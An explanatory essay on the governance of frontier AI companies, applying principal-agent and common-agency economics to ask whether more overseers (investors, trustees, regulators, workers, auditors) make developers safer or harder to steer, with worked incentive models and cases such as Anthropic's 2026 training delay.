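# Do more principals make AI developers safer or harder to steer?

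## Who an AI developer answers to

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Managers run these companies day to day, but other parties can influence or overrule them. Investors own shares, directors hire and fire the chief executive, and governments set rules. Some developers also have less common overseers because their founders started them as nonprofits or wrote a public mission into their charters. Researchers in corporate governance, the study of such arrangements, have not settled whether giving more parties power over an AI developer makes it safer. More overseers might catch more mistakes, but they might also make conflicting demands and leave managers freer than before.

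Deciding whether to delay a model that would make money but may be dangerous involves most of these parties. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced such a delay. The company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behavior matches human values and intent). Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had listed on the stock market and raised $81 billion. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A six-week delay is a real disadvantage because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei noted in a passage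 of the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Who could press on such a decision, in either direction?

- **Founders** often run the company themselves or hold shares with extra votes, so they may simply make the choice.
- **Investors** can complain to management, vote on shareholder resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares or sue. Schuett (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, gives this list in summarizing a paper written with Peter Cihon and Seth Baum. It is natural to assume that investors want speed, but Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One day's trading is thin evidence about what shareholders want over several years.
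- **Cloud suppliers** rent out the computing power that training needs. They can set terms or withhold capacity, and some are investors too.
- **Employees** can refuse work, quit or go public. Schuett's example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program for classifying drone video: Google workers leaked details to the media and then signed an open letter, and managers took the company out of it.
- **Trustees** look after a mission instead of a return. At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation, and at Anthropic a trust, have a say in who sits on the board.
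- **State attorneys general** enforce American charity law, which gives them a hold over any developer that a nonprofit controls or once controlled.
- **Regulators** can demand tests or documents, impose fines and, where the law allows, keep a model off the market.

### Principals, agents and hidden action

Economists call a party that acts on another's behalf an *agent* and the party it acts for a *principal*. A principal has some power to reward, punish, direct or replace the agent. For an AI developer, the agent is usually management, meaning the chief executive and the senior staff who decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it.

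The relationship is difficult because a principal often cannot see how much effort the agent puts in and has to judge by results. Economists call this problem *hidden action* or moral hazard. For example, the board reads that a model passed its pre-release safety tests, but does not see how hard the testers looked for trouble or whether they stopped early because the launch date was close. Later results may not reveal this either, since a carelessly tested model can run for a year without visible harm. Revenue and launch dates are easy to observe, so a principal who rewards what it can measure will tend to reward those.

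*Common agency* is a situation in which several principals separately try to influence the same agent. When the agent is an AI developer's management, it faces several sets of rewards and threats at once. Economists have formal models of how this affects the agent's incentives.

Scholars disagree about who counts as a principal. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, a study of how states control international organizations, reserve the word for a party that can both grant authority and take it back. They reject a looser usage, which they trace to the economists Bernheim and Whinston, that includes anyone who can affect the agent's incentives, because nearly any strategic interaction would then qualify. Neither a regulator nor a cloud supplier is a principal of an AI developer under their definition, since neither gave management its authority. That seems too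 narrow here. A regulator that can fine a company for a reckless release may change management's behavior as much as a large shareholder does. Although management does not work for the regulator, the law obliges it to respect the interests that the regulator protects, and the regulator can punish it for failing to. Regulators with that kind of power therefore count as principals here, while commentators who can only offer an opinion do not.

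Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish between how much discretion an agent has and how the agent uses it. *Management discretion* is the range of choices that management can make without any principal, or coalition of principals, being able to reverse them. (Hawkins and colleagues call roughly this "autonomy".) Their term for behavior that the principals do not want is "slack", and an agent with wide discretion may still show little of it.

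### When a board is one principal and when it is several

A company's board has several members, but lawyers and economists usually treat it as a single overseer. Political scientists explain why in their work on bodies such as the World Bank, where many governments share control of one management. *Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) treats common agency as one of the two main problems in its account of the bank's lending and reforms between 1980 and 2000. *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) compares different models of the principal in development aid.

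*Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) distinguishes collective principals from separate ones. A *collective principal* is a group whose members must agree before giving the agent a single instruction. If they cannot agree, the existing instruction stands. *Separate principals* each deal with the agent on their own. In Tierney's example, Congress and the President can each monitor, reward or sanction an American federal agency without the other's consent.

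If a board of seven votes four to three to delay a model, the chief executive has one instruction from one principal, and the three who lost have no separate claim on management. But one of the three might represent a large investor and call the chief executive to hint that the next round of funding depends on the launch date. Another director, who has a following among the research staff, might warn that people will leave if testing is cut short. Because each can offer a reward or make a threat without a board vote, management now faces two principals in addition to the board as a whole.

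Tierney would not accept the last step. He considers it an error to model a group member who lobbies alone as a principal, because that member cannot hire, fire or instruct the agent. His main case partly supports him. In 1991 the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM later created a unit to uncover concealment, despite Russian opposition, and in 1998 Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive. The inspectors carried on. Only the Council as a whole could give them new orders, and any of its five permanent members could block an order. The United States had also objected, without success, to an intelligence-analysis unit that UNSCOM set up for itself.

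Two years earlier, however, Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had described the UN inspectors in Iraq as having little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Whichever is more accurate, a single member's leverage outside the vote seems to be what matters. As Tierney argues, a director with only a seat and an opinion is not a separate principal, but one who also controls money, staff or a contract that management needs is one in practice.

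Money is the most common lever of this kind. Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argues that when donors restrict how the United Nations can spend their voluntary contributions, authority over spending passes from the members as a group to individual donors. Researchers interviewed by the Graduate Institute in Geneva found that as earmarked money grew at the World Health Organization, individual donors gained control, while both the member states as a group and the organization's own managers lost it.

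UNSCOM had a single collective principal and, on Tierney's account, a great deal of discretion, because that principal was deadlocked. The World Health Organization had many separate funders and less discretion than before. Together, these cases are evidence against assuming that management has more freedom under several separate principals than under one collective principal. Both involve public bodies with no shareholders or competitors, so they show what can happen but provide little evidence of how often it happens in companies.

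### Information, voice, vetoes and appointments

Any party with an interest in a developer may hold some of four things, and it is easy to confuse them.

*Information* is access to what management knows, such as test results, incident reports and launch plans. *Voice* is the ability to put a view to management and have it heard. A *veto* lets its holder stop a decision but not make a different one. The power to *appoint or dismiss* determines who makes the decisions. Vetoes, appointment powers and votes on the board or at a shareholders' meeting are *control rights*, meaning formal powers over the developer. Information and voice are not control rights, although a control right is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it.

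One member of a collective principal can hold a veto. Tierney notes that amending the World Bank's basic rules takes 85 percent of the voting shares, and that the United States was the only member with more than 15 percent, so only it could block a change by itself. A founder with enough shares can do the same wherever a company's charter requires a supermajority.

A veto's effect on safety depends on what happens by default when the board is divided. The model still ships if releases go ahead unless the board stops them, but it is delayed if every release needs the board's approval. A veto that blocks a dangerous release could also block an urgent fix later.

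Outside auditors show why it helps to distinguish the four. Ortutay reports that Amodei's November essay calls for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies who can assess safety practices independently. Such an evaluator may know more than most of the directors, but has no vote or veto and so cannot reward, direct or replace management. That makes the evaluator a *monitor*, a party that observes the agent and reports to others. The UN inspectors in Iraq were also monitors, since they could inspect and report but had to leave enforcement to governments.

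Monitors have some power. In 2002 the US government badly wanted the inspectors to find Iraq in breach, because it needed that finding to win over reluctant members of the Security Council. An audit could similarly sway a divided board. Its influence would depend heavily on who hires the auditor and who gets to read the report. If a law made release conditional on the auditor's approval, the auditor would hold a veto and would no longer be just a monitor.

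### Acting for humanity

Principals are often agents themselves. A director may answer to a venture fund, which answers to a pension fund, which answers to savers. Nielson and Tierney studied two main problems, common agency and long chains like this one. Each link in a chain adds another chance for hidden action.

Trustees who act for "humanity" are agents of a public that did not choose them and cannot dismiss them, whereas savers can at least move their money. Tierney holds that a grant of authority must be revocable in principle, and that an irrevocable one is an "abdication" rather than a delegation. By that test, the public is not a principal of such trustees, regardless of the wording of their charter. In *Agents or Trustees?*, Alter (2008) asked which word suits international courts, while Tierney sees nothing to gain from calling an agent a trustee. For AI developers, the label matters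 less than the practical problem that someone other than the beneficiaries has to hold the trustees to their duty. Courts and attorneys general can do some of this. Voters elect the attorney general in most American states, which gives the public a weak connection to the trustees, though only the public of one state.

A *public benefit corporation* has a similar gap. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit stated in its charter. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce that balance. The directors must also consider affected people who aren't shareholders, but those people can't vote or sue to enforce that duty.

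### Safer and steerable

A developer is *safer* when it puts more effort into safety, makes fewer dangerous releases and corrects its mistakes faster. It is *steerable* when management does what its overseers jointly want. If the overseers disagree, for example because investors want to launch in March and trustees want to wait until September, what they jointly want is the compromise they would reach by bargaining. Management is hard to steer if it can do something that both sides like less than that compromise.

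A developer can be easy to steer without being safe, or the reverse. If investors, founders and trustees all believe that being first matters most, a perfectly steerable management will rush. A cautious chief executive, meanwhile, may hold a model back against the wishes of everyone with power over the company. UNSCOM was hard to steer but, according to Tierney, very good at its job. After the 2003 invasion, an American survey group with far more money and staff found no evidence that Iraq still had the banned weapons.

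Anthropic's delay is harder to classify, though it may well have made the company safer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, with no incident behind it, and said that it could run longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. Both delays are evidence of management's preferences, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if management wanted to launch and its overseers did not. They also don't show whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*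 (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test. Safety that depends on one chief executive's judgment can be lost when that person leaves, which is the main reason to care about steerability as well.

There are three main positions on how having more principals affects an AI developer. One is that it makes the developer safer, because more parties are watching and more of them can stop a dangerous release. The opposing view is that it makes the developer harder to steer, because the principals' demands weaken one another and management can play them off against each other. The third is that the number of principals matters much less than which powers each one holds and whether it can use them alone.

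## A worked model of one developer with several principals

The claim that more principals make a developer harder to steer rests largely on economic models in which principals pay an agent for results. In these models, extra principals usually weaken the agent's incentives. Whether weaker incentives make an AI developer less safe depends on what the incentives rewarded.

### What separate principals get for their money

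*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) sets out the standard model, in which several principals share one agent whose action is hidden. The principals see only the result, such as a launch on time or an incident after release. Each principal announces, without consulting the others, what it will pay for every possible result, and a payment can be negative. The agent adds up the offers and picks an action based only on the total.

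The model covers only separate principals. Bernheim and Whinston count a company's shareholders as one collective principal because a set procedure determines how the company pays its managers.

They first proved that in equilibrium, where no principal can gain by changing its offer alone, the combined offers are the cheapest that would induce the action the agent takes. Suppose an investor and a foundation together pay management $10 million for a level of testing that a different set of bonuses would produce for $8 million. Either of them could change its own offer so that the total matched the cheaper set, and keep the $2 million, so the original offers were not in equilibrium.

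However, the action itself is generally not the one the principals would choose together. When the hidden action is how hard the developer works, and more effort requires steeper bonuses, the developer works too little, because each principal weighs only its share of the gain from extra effort (a third, if there are three principals) against the full extra cost of inducing it.

Separate principals do as well as united ones in three cases: when the agent already prefers what they jointly want, when it does not care which action it takes, and when it is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about its average pay, not how much that pay varies. These are also the cases in which a united group would lose nothing by being unable to see the agent's work. In all other cases, if the agent adjusts smoothly to small changes in the offers, separate principals will not end up with the jointly best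 action.

An AI developer's management can vary the care it puts into testing by small degrees, which meets that last condition, so the result applies to testing. The decision to release is all or nothing, and Bernheim and Whinston note that with only a few possible actions, the joint choice can still be the outcome if it is much better than the alternatives. Principals who would lose heavily from a reckless release may therefore prevent it without coordinating, even while each pays too little for careful testing.

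Much of the trouble comes from hidden action rather than from the number of principals. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) shows that principals with complete information, who can tie payments to the action itself, can reach an efficient outcome while acting separately.

Bernheim and Whinston also considered principals for whom every gain to one is an equal loss to the rest. The principals' offers cancel out, so a risk-averse agent receives the same total pay whatever the outcome and takes the action it finds least burdensome. An investor and a trustee with equal and opposite stakes in a launch date would leave management to follow its own preferences.

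Their remedies resemble a board. In the first, the principals pay an intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. In the second, an outsider pays the principals in a way that aligns their interests. Both restore the joint choice, but the first works only if the rules stop the principals from dealing with the agent directly, and the second only if the rules stop the outsider from doing so. A board whose members also lobby the chief executive privately does not meet the first condition. Side payments among principals who keep their direct access to the agent change nothing, because each principal can undo the others' offers when designing its own.

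### Principals that management can refuse

Bernheim and Whinston distinguish *delegated* common agency, in which several parties choose to hand decisions to the same agent, from *intrinsic* common agency, in which the agent already has the right to decide and others try to influence it. Later economists usually define delegated agency as letting the agent turn down one principal and keep the rest, and intrinsic agency as requiring it to accept all of them or give up the activity.

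Management can usually refuse an investor. If a venture fund offers $2 billion on condition that a model ships by June, management can look for money elsewhere, so the fund's offer has to leave the developer at least as well off as it would be without the deal. A regulator can make the developer worse off by threatening a fine and offering nothing in return, and the developer can escape only by leaving the market. Trustees with the power to appoint directors are more like the regulator. A cloud supplier is somewhere in between, depending on how many others could provide the same computing power.

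### One task and a growing number of principals

Bernheim and Whinston's model is general but gives no numbers. For numbers, economists usually use the model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), in which one principal pays an agent who has several tasks. The paper's main point is that a bonus also directs the agent's attention. If a company pays well for the task it can measure, the agent neglects the others, so a fixed salary can be better even when good measures of output exist.

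The economist Avinash Dixit extended the model to several principals in 1996. His lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009), for Princeton University's *Economics of Uncertainty*, work through a simple version of it.

The model starts with one task. Management chooses an effort *x*, which costs it ½*Cx*². Others see only a measured result, equal to *x* plus random noise. The variance of that noise, *S*, describes how widely results scatter for the same effort. The principal pays a fixed salary plus *a* for each unit of measured result, so *a* is the incentive strength. Management dislikes risk to a degree *r*, so the uncertainty in its bonus costs it the equivalent of ½*rSa*².

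Management raises its effort until another unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at *x* = *a*/*C*. The principal gains *b* from each unit of effort. To keep management in the job, the salary has to cover the costs of effort and risk, so the principal ends up bearing both. It therefore chooses *a* to maximize

*bx* − ½*Cx*² − ½*rSa*², with *x* = *a*/*C*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives *b* = *a*(1 + *rCS*), and so

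*a* = *b* / (1 + *rCS*).

If the measure has no noise or management is not averse to risk, the principal sets a bonus equal to the full value of each unit. Otherwise it sets a smaller one, because a strong bonus on a noisy measure makes management bear risk that the principal could bear at lower cost.

Now let *n* principals each set a bonus on the same result. Principal *i* gains *b*ᵢ from each unit and offers *a*ᵢ, and the total incentive is *a*. Whatever management earns from the others lets principal *i* offer a lower salary, so it counts their bonuses as gains of its own. The same calculation then gives

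*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − *rCSa*.

Each principal starts from what the task is worth to it and subtracts *rCSa*, a charge for risk. Only one management bears the risk, but all *n* principals subtract the charge in full. Adding up their offers gives

*a* = *b* / (1 + *nrCS*),

where *b* is now the value of the task to all of them together. If *rCS* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, the incentive strength is 0.67 with one principal, 0.50 with two and 0.40 with three.

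The formula for *a*ᵢ also gives a negative bonus when a task is worth nothing to a principal (*b*ᵢ = 0). That principal fines management for doing well on the task, and so discourages work that only other principals value. If only one of two principals cares about the task, that one offers 0.75, which is more than a sole principal would offer, and the other offers −0.25. Dixit explains that the fine is a relatively cheap way to reduce management's effort, and therefore the salary needed to keep management in the job.

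Few investors would write such a fine into a contract, but informal versions are easy to imagine. An investor may value the company less after each delay for testing, and a trustee may think worse of a chief executive who ships quickly.

These results depend on *r*. If management is indifferent to risk, *n* drops out and separate principals do exactly as well as united ones, as Bernheim and Whinston's theorem implies. It is hard to know how risk-averse the head of an AI developer is. Most of a founder's wealth may be tied up in the company's shares, which would be a reason to avoid risk, but people who found such companies are probably less cautious than most.

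### Safety and capability competing for effort

With several tasks, the same formulas hold if *a*, *b* and *x* become lists with one entry per task, and *C* and *S* become matrices. Effort is *x* = *C*⁻¹*a*. One principal sets

*a* = (*I* + *rCS*)⁻¹*b*,

and *n* separate principals together set

*a* = (*I* + *nrCS*)⁻¹*b*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. The off-diagonal entries of *C* describe how the tasks interact. If they are positive, the tasks are *substitutes*, and effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. If they are negative, the tasks are *complements*, and effort on one makes the other easier.

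Suppose that management divides its effort between safety and capability, the work of making a model more powerful. The diagonal entries of *C* are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.5, so the tasks compete. Safety is hard to measure, with a noise variance of 2, compared with 0.25 for capability. Management's risk aversion is 1. An investor gains 1 from each unit of capability, and a safety principal, perhaps a foundation or a regulator, gains 1 from each unit of safety. Neither gains anything from the other task.

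Effort is measured relative to what management would do on a fixed salary, with no reward or punishment for anything it does. A negative number means less safety work than that. The last column gives the total benefit of both tasks minus the costs of effort and risk, counting safety as worth 1 per unit even when no principal cares about it.

| Who sets the incentives | Incentive for safety | Incentive for capability | Safety effort | Capability effort | Total value |
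|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor alone | −0.03 | 0.83 | −0.60 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| Investor and a separate safety principal | 0.18 | 0.43 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Investor and two separate safety principals, each with half the stake | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Investor and safety principal merged into one | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Each confined to rewarding its own task | 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
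| Joint optimum without noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An investor alone greatly reduces safety effort, mainly because its reward for capability draws effort away. It barely penalizes safety work directly. When a separate safety principal is added, safety effort rises by 0.55, almost back to the baseline. Slightly more than half of that rise comes from the stronger reward for safety. The rest comes from the weaker reward for capability, which falls by nearly half because the safety principal sets a bonus of −0.29 on capability. The investor sets a bonus of −0.41 on safety, which cancels most of the safety principal's 0.59.

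Weakening incentives for speed can therefore increase safety, even if no one cares about safety. If the single investor is replaced by two who each hold half the stake and set their bonuses separately, they fail to coordinate. Their combined reward for capability drops from 0.83 to 0.71, and safety effort rises from −0.60 to −0.52.

*Biased managers, organizational design, and incentive provision* (Costa, Ferreira and Moreira, 2005) reaches a related conclusion about firms in which an employee may report to one boss or two. Having one boss gives the employee stronger incentives, but having two makes the incentives more balanced and is better when the bosses are heavily biased toward particular activities. An investor who puts no value on safety is an extreme case of bias, which is why the second principal adds so much in the table.

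A third or fourth principal does not necessarily help. Splitting the safety principal's stake between two parties who act separately lowers safety effort slightly, from −0.05 to −0.07, because three principals subtract the charge for risk instead of two, and that charge is largest on the task with the noisiest measure. Splitting the investor's stake instead would give the same figures, because only the number of principals and the total stakes enter the formula. Adding a safety principal helped because someone with power then cared about safety. A new principal who brings no new concern for safety only dilutes the incentives further, and once a safety principal is present, that dilution reduces safety somewhat as well as capability.

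Merging the two principals improves every measure in the table, but it raises safety by only 0.10. Better measurement would raise safety far more. If the noise in the safety measure fell from 2 to 0.25, making safety as easy to measure as capability, the two principals would produce safety effort of 0.38 even if they stayed separate.

The assumption that safety and capability compete is just as important. If they were complements, with −0.5 in place of 0.5, the investor alone would raise safety effort to 0.60 above the baseline, and a separate safety principal would raise it to 1.00. Some safety work probably does complement capability, since customers pay for models that follow instructions reliably, but weeks of testing before a launch do not when a rival is close behind. Murshed (2003), in *Strategic Interaction, Aid Effectiveness and the Formation of Aid Policies*, used a similar model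 of aid agencies that answer to several parties, and found that incentives weaken as principals are added and when their tasks compete. He recommended making the tasks more complementary and having the principals cooperate. An AI developer's principals could make safety and capability more complementary by, for instance, requiring a safety certificate for a large customer contract.

### Confining each principal to its own task

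In his notes, Dixit suggests a different remedy. If a principal cannot observe the result of the other's task, or a rule forbids it to reward or punish that result, it cannot pay management to neglect the task. In his version, where the tasks do not compete for effort, this fully restores the incentives that the principals would have chosen together. With *rCS* at 0.5, each incentive rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

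The remedy works much less well when the tasks compete. In the table, confinement moves safety effort only from −0.05 to −0.03 but nearly doubles capability effort, so an investor would welcome it more than a safety regulator would. The investor can no longer fine safety work, and the safety principal can no longer fine speed. Each can only offer a bonus on its own task, which it uses to pull effort away from the other. Both bonuses end up higher than a merged principal would set, management bears more risk, and total value falls below what the two principals achieved without confinement.

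Confinement is also hard to enforce. Dixit doubts that anyone could separate information in this way in politics, and a developer's launches are very public. Limiting what principals know may not be in their interest, either. In *Information alliance in common agency*, Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues (2026) modeled two principals with independent projects and the same agent, whose effort neither can see. They found that a principal gains by telling the other how its own project turned out, which is evidence against treating secrecy between principals as a general cure. But the projects in the model have no physical link, unlike safety and capability work in one company, so the result does not settle whether an AI developer's overseers should pool what they know.

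*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which principals check more or less closely depending on what they have already seen. For example, an investor's bonus for a capable new model might trigger a safety audit whose result affects the payout. Management then has a reason to see the two tasks as complementary sources of income, even though they compete for its time. The scheme works only if management's risk aversion falls fast enough as it gets richer, which would be hard to check for any particular chief executive.

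### When management knows its own costs

In the models so far, principals cannot see effort but know how costly it is. Management often knows more about this cost than the principals do. A chief executive may know that another month of testing would cost little, but tell a regulator that it would be ruinous.

A principal facing this problem has to pay developers to report their costs honestly. If it offers generous terms to developers with high costs, those with low costs will claim to have high ones. The extra profit a low-cost developer keeps as a result is its *information rent*. To reduce this rent, the principal asks less of developers that report high costs, which makes a false report less attractive. It gives up some useful work in order to pay less.

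Several principals can each make this cut. *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2018) studies an agent that must accept all its principals or none. In the equilibrium the paper singles out, each of the *n* principals tries to reduce the same rent, and the distortion is *n* times as large as with one principal.

Suppose that a unit of safety work costs the developer between 0 and 1, with every cost in that range equally likely, and that only the developer knows the actual cost. The principals' combined benefit from one more unit is 2 minus the amount already done. If everyone knew that the cost was 0.5, the best amount would be 1.5 units. If only the developer knows this, it does 1 unit for a single principal and 0.5 units for two separate principals. With three, it does none, although every principal wants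 some.

Martimort and Stole found that when the principals instead care about different activities, and each can pay only for its own, the outcome depends on whether the activities are complements or substitutes.

Suppose one regulator oversees security against theft, another oversees testing, and work on each makes the other easier. When the security regulator cuts its demands, testing becomes harder for the developer, so the testing regulator gets less testing and cuts its own demands further. Both activities fall below the level a single regulator would choose.

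When the tasks are substitutes, the cuts partly offset each other. If a safety regulator asks for less, management has more effort to spare for the investor, and vice versa. Each principal therefore has a reason to keep its demands high, and the distortion is smaller than under a merged principal. Management also keeps more of the rent. This agrees with the confined case in the table, where each principal could reward only its own task and both bonuses rose above the merged level.

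Martimort and Stole found that an agent that can refuse one principal and keep the other is more likely to take part than under a single principal if the activities are substitutes, and less likely if they are complements. When the agent must accept both or neither, participation always falls. A government that adds a second compulsory regulator may therefore drive some developers out of its market, as well as change how the rest behave.

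### Money, votes and vetoes

The model allows only linear schemes, which pay a fixed amount per unit of result, while real bonus schemes have thresholds and caps. This simplification is easier to defend than some of the others. Zuo (2026) shows in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* that a principal who knows the average result of each level of effort, but not how results scatter around it, does best in the worst case with a linear scheme. That limited knowledge fits AI safety fairly well, since nobody has a good estimate of how often a carefully tested model still causes serious harm. With several principals, any set of schemes has a linear counterpart (possibly with a fixed payment added) that leaves each principal at least as well off in its worst case. But Zuo's agent does not mind risk, while in Dixit's model the number of principals matters because the agent is risk-averse.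 Zuo's result therefore supports the use of linear payments but has no bearing on the dilution.

The negative bonuses are more doubtful. In the table, the investor and the safety principal both fine management for success at the other's task, but lobbyists and donors often cannot collect fines. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) models interest groups that try to influence a policymaker whose effort they cannot see. The result is efficient if payments can be negative. Otherwise, groups that want the same thing leave one another to pay for it, and the result is inefficient. An AI developer's principals have more ways to punish than a lobbyist does, since they can withhold money, impose penalties or dismiss people. But two foundations that could only give grants for safety work might each wait for the other to pay.

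The model also treats the noise in the safety measure as fixed. In practice, principals can spend money to reduce it by hiring auditors or running their own tests, but when there are several principals, each may leave that work to the others.

Trustees and workers fit the model least well because they seldom pay management anything. A trust may appoint directors and employees may elect some, and both act mostly through votes. Part of the reasoning still applies, because the threat of dismissal works somewhat like a very large fine. If trustees might remove a chief executive after an accident and investors might do so after a missed launch, the executive faces opposed incentives. But a director's vote counts only as part of a majority, and the formula for separate principals does not apply to a board that issues one instruction.

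A veto differs even more from a bonus. Two safety principals who each hold half the stake produce a slightly weaker incentive than one who holds all of it. Giving two parties a veto each doesn't have this effect, because either can block a release regardless of what the other wants. But when a decision needs both parties' approval, they can obstruct each other, which may give managers more discretion.

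## The case that more principals make developers safer

People who want more parties to have power over AI developers can accept most of this theory. In the worked example, safety improved most when a party that cared about it joined an investor that did not. Supporters of wider control think most AI developers still need to add a party that cares about safety, because the people a model could harm have little say over its release. They also expect several overseers to notice more problems than one, and to be harder to corrupt and less likely to be reckless.

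### Power for the people who bear the harm

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and leave good causes to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that this works only when shareholders can use the profits to undo the damage. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Walmart may do more to prevent mass killings by not selling the magazines than a concerned shareholder could by spending the profits on gun control. Harm from a dangerous AI model would probably be just as hard to undo with donations.

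They also imagine a company that can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or $100 while causing none. Society does better with the clean option ($100 against $90), but a board that maximizes profit will pollute. A shareholder vote might go the other way. A shareholder who counts each dollar of harm to others as λ dollars, with λ between 0 and 1, votes for the clean option if 100 > 150 − 60λ, which requires λ to be above 5/6.

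Even if most shareholders would vote that way, a takeover could defeat them. Suppose the clean company is worth $100 and would be worth $150 if it polluted. A bidder who cares only about money can offer, say, $120 for it, intending to make it pollute. Each small shareholder knows that one person's choice will hardly affect the outcome, so they all sell. No bidder could profit from doing the opposite, because buying the polluting company for $150 and cleaning it up would lose $50. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They accept that American law now prevents most such takeovers, but think that boards may still drift if they believe the law obliges them to maximize the share price.

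Hart and Zingales's preferred remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Investors seem willing to use such power. *The New Corporate Governance* describes a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for actions that may lower a company's market value. Hart and Zingales are less hopeful about benefit corporations, since courts rarely second-guess boards and a mission statement is hard to enforce.

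Hart and Zingales's example shows why shareholder votes might not be enough, although they do not propose giving power to outsiders. The people who suffer the $60 of damage from pollution have no vote. Even unusually considerate shareholders, with a λ of 0.8, would vote to pollute because they value that option at $102 after subtracting the harm.

*Ethical and Safe AI Development* (Ferreras, 2025) proposes giving workers more power by creating two chambers of representatives in an AI company, one for investors and one for workers. The two chambers would choose top management together, and the workers' chamber could veto the main strategic decisions. This goes further than codetermination, a legal right of employees to elect some of a company's directors. Workers in large German companies elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders choose the chair, who has the casting vote. Codetermination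 therefore does not give workers a veto, whatever it has done for safety in other industries.

Friedman would leave governments to deal with the harm. Ferreras answers that people inside AI companies know much more than regulators, and know it sooner, so regulators tend either to stifle useful work or to let the companies shape the rules. Safety rules suited cars because a car has a specific use and a short list of possible safety features. AI developers keep changing what they are building and what it is for, so Ferreras wants the people doing the work to take part in each decision.

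However, an AI developer's workers are not typical of the people it might harm, because many own shares in the company and can lose money if a launch is delayed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for making AI companies more democratic, recommends worker-run committees but warns against relying on employees to act in the public interest when a small elite among them stands to gain a great deal. One of its examples, the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, created employee shares with ten times the usual votes, which gives employees more power but leaves them with an interest in the share price.

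The Collective Intelligence Project would therefore bring in the public as well. A council of experts and ordinary people, with rotating members, could hold a seat on the board. An outside organization could own a "golden share" that would let it stop the company if the company violated its mission in certain ways. The board seat and the golden share are control rights, but the proposal leaves open whether the council's decisions would bind the company. If they did not, and the council had no board seat, it could only give its views.

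Another objection is that stopping one developer may not prevent the harm. Hart and Zingales consider a company that would lose its market to a more polluting rival if it chose the clean option, but do not settle what its shareholders should do. Similarly, a worker or public veto at one AI developer may not prevent harm when a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model. A veto is more useful at a company that is well ahead of its rivals, or whose rivals would slow down if it did.

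### More people checking

The usual argument for having several monitors is that one may catch what another misses. Suppose a monitor catches half of the dangerous flaws in a new model. Three monitors working independently will all miss a flaw one time in eight, so together they catch 87.5 percent. But if each relaxes because the other two are watching, and catches only 20 percent, together they catch 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent, slightly less than one diligent monitor would.

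*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) explains how this can happen even when the overseers want the same thing. In its model, two legislative committees want a government agency to complete a project cheaply, but only the agency knows how much of the cost it could avoid. Either committee can pay for an audit that may reveal this, and both committees learn the result. If an audit that is certain to succeed costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to each committee, neither will order it, although it is worth $12 million to them together.

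More reliable audits can leave committees less likely to learn the truth. Suppose the truth is worth $10 million to each of two committees and an audit costs $2.4 million. When an audit has a 59 percent chance of success, each committee orders one, and their combined chance of learning the truth is 83 percent. When the chance of success rises to 61 percent and one committee has ordered an audit, a second is no longer worth its cost to the other. They end up with one audit and a 61 percent chance of learning the truth, and their joint benefit after costs falls from $11.8 million to $9.8 million.

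An AI developer's overseers could easily get into this position. A regulator, a foundation and a large investor might all want a thorough test of a model, and each might expect to see the others' results. Gibson (2017) argues in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* that American intelligence agencies have this problem in practice. Each scandal leads to calls for more overseers, and having too many encourages each overseer to neglect the work.

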